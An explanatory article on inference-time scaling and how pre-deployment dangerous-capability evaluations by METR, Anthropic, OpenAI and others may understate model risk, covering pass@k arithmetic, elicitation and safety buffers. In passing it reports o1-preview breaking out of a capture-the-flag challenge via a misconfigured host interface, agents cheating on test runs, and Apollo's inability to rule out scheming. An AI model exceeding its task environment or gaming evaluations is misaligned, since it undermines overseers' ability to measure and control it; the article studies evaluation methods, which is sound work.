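# Inference-time scaling and the fear that pre-deployment tests understate AI risk

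## What a dangerous-capability test measures, and what more inference compute changes

Inference-time scaling means getting better results from a trained AI model by using more computation each time it runs. The model can work on a problem for longer or make many attempts at it. Researchers call this computation inference compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

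A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Developers and outside testers usually run these tests before a model's release, with fixed limits on computation and time. People who use the model afterwards may give it more of both, so a model that failed a task in testing might later succeed. This is why some researchers fear that pre-deployment tests understate risk. The worry dates back to 2023 and became urgent in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

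According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, a dangerous-capability test measures performance on proxy tasks, which should give strong evidence of how close a model is to a capability threshold. The threshold is a level of ability that would open the way to severe harm. Developers say in advance that they will apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Testers use proxies because they cannot measure the harm itself. In the paper's example, they cannot directly check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI help, but they can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. In other tests, people attempt a difficult task with a model's help, or the model acts on its own as an agent over many steps. Inference compute matters most for agents, since answering a multiple-choice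 question takes little work, while breaking into a computer system can take a great deal.

### Who runs the tests, and what the results decide

Developers test their own models and turn the results into ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on November 17, 2026, groups its tests by capability threshold, with one set for "High" biological capability, for example, and another for "Critical". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. In AI self-improvement, it rated Astra High and Sol below that level. OpenAI launched both versions the same day, so a high rating does not by itself stop a release, but it affects which safeguards the developer has to put around the model.

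Outside groups test models on a tight schedule. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The work had an effect. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, does similar work on AI agents, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

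Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has typically had access to models before release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep their September 2026 models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The American testers work in a small centre at the Commerce Department, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI and stopped publishing its reports, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), so outsiders have little way of knowing how much compute its testers allow the models.

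These tests can overstate the risk in one respect, because testers often get a less restricted model than ordinary users do. NIST notes that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and SecureBio also worked with a variant that had no biological safeguards. The fear that tests understate the risk is about the limits on inference compute that testers leave in place.

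### The steps of an agent test

An agent test uses tasks with a clear end. In a capture-the-flag task, which is common in cybersecurity, the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Testers can measure how hard tasks are by paying skilled people to do them and timing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

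A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to run commands. The scaffold passes the instructions to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the output so that the model can choose its next step. The available tools might include a command line and a web browser. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, messages, or tokens, which are the word-pieces that models read and write. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens the model may process in one attempt.

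METR tests a model in two stages. Its staff first try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where they pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they launch six independent runs on every task in a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Scoring is automatic, but people then review runs in which the agent may have cheated, and staff check whether the model had enough tokens.

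These last checks can matter more than all the earlier steps. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting disputed runs as successes raised METR's long-task estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol above 270 hours. METR calculated three figures under different rules and considered none of them robust.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. In March 2024 METR published example guidelines for it, which sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Failures involving token limits fall into more than one category. If a wrongly set limit stops a run early, that is a bug, and the tester should fix it and run the task again. If an agent checks each step so carefully that it exhausts its budget, the guidelines class the failure as a "tradeoff", because a fix that helps on this task might hurt on others. The tester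 may then fix it, or make a reasonable attempt on the dev set and let any later failures stand. The tester therefore has some discretion over whether to attribute a failure to the model or to the limit. METR described the guidelines as informed guesswork that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

### Three ways to outdo a test

If a model fails a task within its budget, a user could let it keep working. AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability* describes this as serial compute, one long run in which the agent can explore and fix its mistakes. Some tasks can only be done this way. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only if you know what you already tried.

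Serial work needs a large token budget, a scaffold that can keep a long history usable, and feedback that lets the agent detect a wrong step. AISI found that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. In those areas, the agents' success rates kept rising with the budget. On HealthBench, a set of health-care tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, and for cyberattacks those may well be the worrying ones.

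The user could instead run many separate attempts, each starting from scratch, which is called parallel compute. Fifty one-hour attempts give an agent more chances to succeed, but this helps only if a single attempt has some chance of success and somebody can tell which one succeeded. They do not let the agent do a job that needs fifty hours of connected work, because no attempt can build on another.

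A user could also keep the compute the same and write a better scaffold. eWeek describes a July 2026 preprint on Leni, an agent system for businesses, which scored 11 percentage points above its underlying model on a spreadsheet benchmark and roughly 15 points above it on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Improving a scaffold takes engineering skill more than tokens, and it requires a way to measure whether each change helped. Testers have a few weeks for this. METR points out in its guidelines that many users may try many different approaches after a wide release, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

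### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Evaluators measure the value of extra attempts with pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The measure comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Take a single task, and let every attempt be independent with the same chance p of success. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success is

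pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in ten attempts and about 92% in fifty. A tester who made only one attempt would record a failure 19 times out of 20. Even six runs, the number METR uses, would all fail about 74% of the time. Longer serial work and better scaffolds raise the chance of success per attempt rather than the number of attempts, and the effects compound. If a new scaffold raises that chance to 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises to 65%.

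Testers have to estimate p. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, so the HumanEval researchers derived an unbiased estimate. For n attempts with c successes, it is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This estimate works only for k up to n, and it is zero if no attempt succeeded, however few attempts there were.

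The simple formula also goes badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on around one-third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose for simplicity that each mixed task has a p of 50%. The average success rate is then also 50%, and the formula would give 99.9% after ten attempts. If the always-failed tasks are out of reach, the right answer is about 67%, because retrying them doesn't help. However, a task that failed in all of a handful of runs may just have a low p.

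A user who doesn't have the answer must also work out which attempt succeeded. The scorer of a test has the answer, so pass@k counts a problem as solved even if only one of thousands of attempts is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how much this matters on mathematics problems with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers had to select a final answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, the largest improvement from any method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

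That gap is large, and more attempts widen it. A majority vote fails wherever the model's most common answer is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) names a few areas where a dependable check exists: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant, and numerical answers with a key. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that incorrect programs can pass test suites, and that extra compute alone cannot separate these programs from correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work in which the best number of attempts was often small with checks this imperfect.

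This is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. An attacker trying to get into a server usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so pass@k is a fair guide to what the attacker could achieve, though it leaves out the cost of the attempts and the risk that failed ones alert the defender. Someone with fifty candidate protocols for making a pathogen can only find out which ones work by testing each in a laboratory.

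### Lower bounds and upper bounds

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, which sets a lower bound on its capability, though it may be able to do much more. A failure proves only that one attempt failed with a particular scaffold and budget. But a decision to release a model without stronger safeguards requires an upper bound, some assurance that the model's capability does not exceed a certain level. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity observes that developers justify deployment partly by pointing to upper bounds on risk. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot supply such a bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a model's full capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous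 capabilities* (2024) likewise treats test results as an estimate of the lower bound in its mathematical model of testing.

The problem affects only some ratings. OpenAI would have no reason to lower its Critical rating for GPT-6.2 in cybersecurity if the model had more compute. But more compute could in principle overturn the finding that Sol falls below High in self-improvement, because that finding depends on what Sol failed to do.

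It takes many repeated failures to show that a success is unlikely. Six failures in six runs are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 39% per attempt. To be equally confident that a user with several attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 58 straight failures for each attempt the user gets, by the pass@k formula, or roughly 580 for a user with ten. These figures apply to one scaffold and one budget per attempt. A better scaffold changes the success rate per attempt, so testers would have to start the count again.

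Testers can look at how far the model fell short. If it fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, extra compute would have to improve its performance a lot to make it dangerous. Scoring partial progress by milestones helps distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, accepts the argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm, but only with a large margin of safety, because it is hard to rule out that later scaffolds will make AI systems dangerous.

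That margin gets harder to show as models improve. Anthropic had used a set of tests to rule out a capability level it calls ASL-4 in earlier models, but by early 2026 its Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed them out. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the company instead relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers to argue that the model fell short of ASL-4. They said Claude could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

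## Post-training gains and the first safety margins, 2023 to August 2024

Well before o1 appeared, testers expected models to become more capable after release, and some tried to decide how large a safety margin to leave for this. Anthropic made an early attempt in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The company acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, so it designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous.

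### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The policy, which took effect in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help. A model also belonged in ASL-3 if post-training work costing less than 1% of its total training cost could make it meet either condition. Such work includes fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) and better prompts, tools and scaffolds.

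Anthropic expressed its safety margin in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for better training methods. It intended its tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, and it promised to retest after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore increase its effective compute almost fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic also promised tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

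For self-replication, Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model, and aimed for tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought somebody could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. The alarm went off if the model passed at least half the tasks. This rule is strict because, by the pass@k formula, a model with the same chance of success on every task would probably set off the alarm once that chance exceeded about 7% per attempt.

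The margin rested on some guesses. Anthropic chose the 50% threshold as a cautious way to implement the sixfold buffer, but cited no experiment showing that the two matched. It also assumed that post-training gains would arrive slowly enough for a test every three months to catch them. The 1% limit covered what a thief might spend fine-tuning a stolen model, but it hardly applied to a user who only ran the model for longer. For that user the relevant limit was the test's inference budget, which Anthropic set at roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. It planned to raise this figure to allow for known efficiency improvements that it had not yet implemented.

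Anthropic also planned for the possibility that its tests had missed something. If a deployed model later proved able to pass them, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

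### Measuring gains in training compute

Whether a factor of six is enough depends on how much post-training work can add. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this for a range of techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Each technique had its own benchmark, and ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a reading test, so they converted every improvement into the extra training compute needed to achieve the same result. They called this the compute-equivalent gain.

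The calculation starts with a model trained with compute C. The next step is to measure its performance with the technique added, and then to estimate the compute C′ that would produce the same performance without it. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is verification, in which a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the one it rates most likely to be correct. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed one with 175 billion that had none. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from verification was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. They ran no experiments of their own and worked out most of their figures from published comparisons like this one, so many are lower bounds.

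| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| LATS (an agent scaffold that searches over possible actions) | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
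| Verification (choosing among 100 solutions) | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and preferences) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | about 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Running the model could cost up to 200 times as much as before, but that matters far less to one determined user than to a company serving millions. Even at 200 times the usual price, an answer would cost a tiny fraction of the roughly $50 million that Davidson and colleagues estimated for the computing used to train GPT-4.

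Repeated attempts also did well by this measure. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, did better with a million samples per problem than a 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. A high figure may only mean that extra training compute does little for that benchmark, which makes any other improvement look enormous by comparison. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from a few models to get a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, and they acknowledged that some of their estimates looked implausible. Gains were also limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, for example, showed no significant improvement at translation even though it could use a translation system. Multiplying the figures together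 would probably overstate the combined gain, since a second technique is likely to add less once the first is in place.

Even so, the estimates suggest that a sixfold buffer is small. Missing one typical technique could use up most of it, and a model close to its next scheduled test would have only a factor of 1.5 left. Anthropic could reply that it had promised to test with the best techniques it knew, so the buffer only had to cover later gains. But Davidson and colleagues expected substantial later gains, partly because larger models often gained more from a technique than small ones did.

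They advised developers to test with the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound, and apply safeguards at a lower capability than the one that causes concern. A developer could do this by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass before safeguards apply. They thought a smaller margin could be enough if the developer monitored how customers used the model and could cut off a dangerous enhancement. The developer can no longer do this if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

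### METR's guidelines

In March 2024 METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing autonomous AI agents, in which allowing for later improvement is a separate step. The tester first runs the model on tasks at seven levels of difficulty. Tasks at level n take a skilled person between 4^n and 4^(n+1) minutes, starting from n = 0. Adding up the average success rates at all the levels gives a total, L, which the tester converts into a horizon in hours:

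H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds every time at the lowest level, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four, and never at anything harder. Its score, L, is about 3.3, and its horizon is 1.7 hours. The tester then adjusts this score for the improvement that further elicitation or training might bring, and compares the adjusted score with the danger threshold. If later work would add ten percentage points at three of the levels, L would rise by 0.3, and the tester should judge the model by a horizon of about 2.6 hours.

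METR did not say how large the adjustment should be in general, and it offered only one threshold, a very conservative one. It thought a catastrophe risk above 0.1% was unlikely for a model with a measured horizon below one hour, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold.

The adjustment is only as accurate as the score it starts from, which depends on elicitation. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks testers to begin by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools. The scaffold should at least let the model reason step by step, run commands, and continue working on tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, testers should use whichever performs best. METR expected AI companies to have better scaffolds than its own, including ones that use more inference compute to choose each action.

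The tester then reads the failed runs and sorts them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, give up with most of its token budget unspent, or submit an answer without checking it. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct such a failure, and it should recur in the same form. The tester must deal with every spurious failure, even on the final test set, by fixing it and rerunning the task, correcting the run and letting it continue, or counting the run as a success.

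"Real" failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept or lose track of something it learned earlier in the task. The tester should try to reduce these failures on the practice tasks but count them as failures on the final test. Practice can end once the tester has dealt with all the spurious failures and either every major kind of failure or the five most important causes.

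This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it relies on a judgement about what later users will manage to fix. METR asked testers to vouch for that judgement by declaring that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believed their safety margin was sufficient. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat the result, and someone would later compare the projected capability with what the model turned out to do. METR did not expect testers to rule out every surprise, noting that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week.

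METR asked for a token budget worth at least twice what a person would charge for the task. It recognised that a model might still be dangerous at 20 times the human price, but saw little reason to spend that much because it generally did not "see agents making good use of much larger amounts of compute". The suite contained almost no tasks where one success in many attempts would be enough, such as building a bioweapon. For those, METR suggested in its FAQ something like ten times the budget, which the agent could divide between separate attempts and one long run.

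### METR's measurements on GPT-4

METR had some evidence for its view of inference compute. In a companion study, METR (2024) measured how much agents built on GPT-4 improved, first through OpenAI's post-training and then through METR's attempts to improve them further. The test set had 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult science questions. Each agent got 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

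With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 before any post-training succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6 points). This 25-point gain was about as large as the one METR's best agent made when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. For its most elaborate agent, it also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. At each step, this agent generated eight possible actions and took the one the second model rated highest. Its success rate was 38%, again give or take 6 points. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, despite what METR called nontrivial effort.

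METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. If so, a modest safety margin would be enough for testers. The agents' success rates had also levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger token budget seemed unlikely to raise them much.

This result warrants caution for several reasons. Question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the final score, and many of them gave the agent little to test or debug. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI may have done less to optimise. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it did not try several obvious techniques. On the other hand, METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to perform well, which probably exaggerated the gain from OpenAI's post-training. METR expected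 "substantial headroom to remain".

The study also found that two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. A tester who had picked either of them would have underestimated GPT-4 without being obviously careless.

### Two results from mid-2024

METR's agents had spent their tokens on one long run per task. In July 2024 *Large Language Monkeys* tested many separate attempts per task instead and found much larger gains. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Each DeepSeek attempt cost about 0.7 cents, so 250 came to roughly $1.80 per problem.

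The improvement followed a fairly regular pattern. On most tasks,

pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are numbers fitted to each model and task. A regular curve suggests that testers might predict the effect of many attempts from a few. But the fit was poor for one model on formal mathematics proofs, and some models never got started. The Pythia family of small models solved no problem at all in a set of programming-contest tasks, even with 10,000 attempts at each, while another small model, Gemma-2B, went from 0.02% to 7.1%. After one attempt the two would have looked almost equally hopeless.

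A month later, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether inference compute could replace a larger model. They gave competition mathematics problems to PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and tested two ways of using extra compute. In one, the model repeatedly revised its own answer. In the other, a second model scored each step of a solution and guided a search for better ones. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revision and fresh starts worked best on harder ones. By matching the mixture to the difficulty, they could use as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256, and still beat the usual method of picking the best of many independent answers.

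They then compared this with training a model about 14 times larger. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. A developer that keeps the smaller model can spend the difference on inference, and for the same total it can multiply the compute behind each answer by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it saw in training. For M = 14 and R = 0.16, the lowest ratio they tried, the smaller model gets about 258 times its normal inference compute. At R = 22, the highest, it gets only about 16 times. When R was low, the smaller model with extra compute beat the larger one on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions extra inference compute helped very little, and the larger model usually won.

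Comparing spending on training with spending on inference makes sense for a developer deciding what to build. But an attacker with access to a finished model can spend every extra dollar on inference, because somebody else has already paid for the training. The result on hard questions was more reassuring for safety, since extra inference apparently wouldn't help much with a dangerous task far beyond a model's ability. It might still help with a task the model only just failed.

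Later studies supported the finding with other models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) showed that, with the right method, a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform one with 405 billion on a mathematics benchmark. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models. No method was best in every case, but the best result from any method kept rising with the compute budget. A tester who tries only one method can therefore easily miss some of the gain.

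### Models trained to think for longer

The models in these early studies were not very good at using extra time. Snell and colleagues found that even strong commercial models lacked the skills to revise and check their work, so they had to fine-tune PaLM 2 to do both. Even then, when the model simply kept revising, it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers expected developers to train future models for these skills directly.

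METR's protocol also mentions that testers who concentrate on visible failures might miss a technique that improves a model's reasoning in general. But neither METR's budget of twice the human cost nor Anthropic's sixfold buffer specifically allowed for such a technique. Under METR's guidelines, a tester would have classed muddled reasoning about a difficult concept as a real limitation and let the failure stand.

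OpenAI's o1 was the kind of model Snell and colleagues had expected. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed on the order of ten times as much training compute to match early reasoning models such as o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. That increase is larger than Anthropic's whole buffer.

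That jump came with a new model, so OpenAI could detect it by running new tests. The token budget was a harder problem. METR could treat 500,000 tokens as generous because its GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by that point. Testers could no longer assume that a model trained to make good use of longer thinking would stop improving at the same point, or within their budget.

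## The tests of o1-preview and o1, September to December 2024

OpenAI released its first models trained to think for longer, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. The full version, o1, followed on December 5. Outside groups tested versions of the models before each release and found it hard to say how capable the models could become with more compute or better software around them.

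### How o1 learned to reason at length

According to their system card (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI trained o1-preview and o1-mini to write out a chain of thought before answering. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. During training the models learned to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Snell and colleagues had needed to fine-tune PaLM 2 specifically to get some of these skills.

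A longer chain of thought uses more inference compute, and o1 could also benefit from compute spent on extra answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* gives o1's scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. The earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%.

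Neither method of choosing an answer needs the answer key, so a user could in principle get the same gains. That makes the result more worrying than the Llama results in *Large Language Monkeys*, where choosing among thousands of attempts without a key barely helped. But the exam has only 15 problems, so the rise from 74% to 93% is about three more correct answers. It also tests short mathematical problems, for which a good scoring function is easier to build than for most kinds of dangerous work.

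### METR's test of o1-preview

METR received an early version of o1-preview on August 26, o1-mini on August 28 and o1-preview itself on September 3. It tested them until September 9, so it had six days with o1-preview, less time than its full process usually takes.

In a basic scaffold, both models seemed to struggle with tools and often responded badly to feedback from their environment. o1-preview scored below public models that METR had already tested. OpenAI had not trained either model to run code or edit files, which may explain much of this weak performance. But both seemed better than public models at writing code in a single step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

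METR therefore built a scaffold around these strengths, in which o1-preview and o1-mini advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested, did in METR's standard scaffold. The same adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models. Running every model in the standard scaffold would have ranked o1-preview too low, even though that seems like the fairest way to compare models.

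Selecting among several options takes extra inference compute, because the agent generates options it never uses. METR's adapted scaffold also changed o1-preview's role from acting to advising, so the improvement does not show how much the extra compute alone contributed.

The models also made some progress on two of seven tasks that METR had drawn from difficult AI research. They did somewhat worse than the best public model, but problems with the speed of OpenAI's interface made the comparison imprecise.

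METR concluded that neither model outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. A small amount of work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limitations of o1-preview. METR believed that more inference compute or a little fine-tuning would produce better results than it had measured.

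METR's study of GPT-4 had suggested that better scaffolds add little once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent. The o1-preview result is compatible with that finding, because OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned o1-preview in this way. If a developer releases a reasoning model first and teaches it to use tools later, the first round of tests misses a large, fairly predictable gain.

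Some later evidence suggests that o1-preview was stronger than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, lists a METR time horizon of about 20 minutes for o1-preview and 11 minutes for that version of Sonnet. This fits METR's warning that its September result was too low but doesn't prove it, because METR used a different measure in September.

### OpenAI's tests and the final version of o1-preview

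OpenAI ran its own hacking tests, using more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges. The model had 12 attempts at each challenge, and each attempt could last up to 60 rounds of tool use. A near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither version solved any of the university challenges.

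Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the attempts or rounds had changed. The model had changed a little, and it scored 16 points higher on the easiest challenges and nearly tripled its score on the hardest. OpenAI observed that the final version roughly matched a research version without the additional safety training, so the near-final version may have lost some ability in that training, which the final version then recovered. Whatever the cause, testing only the near-final version would have understated the released model's abilities, even if the released model used no extra tokens.

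These jumps probably did not change any decision. OpenAI did not use the high-school challenges to rate risk, and it rated both models Low in cybersecurity. Its rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated Medium or below after safety measures, so the hacking tests would have affected the release only if they had understated the risk by two levels, as Low instead of High.

The margin was smaller in biology, where OpenAI rated both models Medium, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release, because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. On a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory protocols, the final o1-preview scored 81%, compared with about 73% for the near-final version. OpenAI's main reason for not rating the models higher was that non-experts would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills to create a threat.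 More inference compute does not provide those skills directly, although better advice from a model might help someone acquire them.

Results in OpenAI's biology tests also depended heavily on the choice of scaffold. OpenAI asked agents to do some of a laboratory assistant's computer work, with ten attempts at each task. One scaffold, from the software-testing company Ranger, let the models work through a web browser. o1-mini placed a DNA order in all ten attempts with this scaffold and in none without it. On another task, finding a published virus sequence, o1-preview succeeded in all ten attempts without the browser scaffold and in none with it. With either setup alone, a tester would have recorded a complete failure on a task that one of the models could do reliably.

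The number of attempts also differed from test to test. On coding questions from its job interviews, OpenAI reported results with up to 128 attempts, because the questions came with tests that would identify a correct program. For multiple-choice questions it took the most common of 32 answers, and for real software problems it allowed five tries. Each choice was reasonable for its test, but OpenAI's ratings therefore combined results from very different amounts of inference compute, and none of those results shows where more compute would stop helping.

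Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Most of the professional hacking challenges that the o1 models solved had shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. In one attempt, a fault stopped the target system from starting. o1-preview scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, used it to start a new copy of the target and read the flag from its logs. It did not carry out the exploit the challenge was meant to require, but it showed the kind of persistence that makes extra time useful to an agent.

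Apollo Research, which tests whether models might scheme against their developers, had a similar problem to METR's. It believed o1-preview could not scheme in a way that would lead to catastrophic harm, but called this a subjective judgement because its tests could not definitively rule out such scheming. Apollo had used basic agents and made only a modest effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

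### METR's December test and the spurious failures

By December, METR had also tested a checkpoint of the full o1, a version saved before training was complete. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings from OpenAI's December system card in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. With a scaffold tailored to the model, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. That was about double the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by thezvi's reading.

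A model can match the overall performance of people given two hours per task without having a two-hour time horizon, which would require it to complete half of all two-hour tasks. METR's tasks included some that take much longer than two hours, and people who must stop after two hours will fail many of those. The two-hour figure is therefore consistent with o1-preview's time horizon of only 20 minutes.

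METR did not consider the result a good upper bound on the model's abilities. Its first efforts to tailor the scaffold had again raised performance significantly, and about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the available tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training. METR was also impressed by the model's reasoning. The model succeeded on one reasoning task that no public model had managed in METR's tests.

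The 70% figure is striking because METR's guidelines from March had asked testers to deal with every spurious failure, and the o1 test fell well short of that. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, and 70% of its 60 failures, or 42, are spurious. Turning half of those 42 into successes would raise its total to 61.

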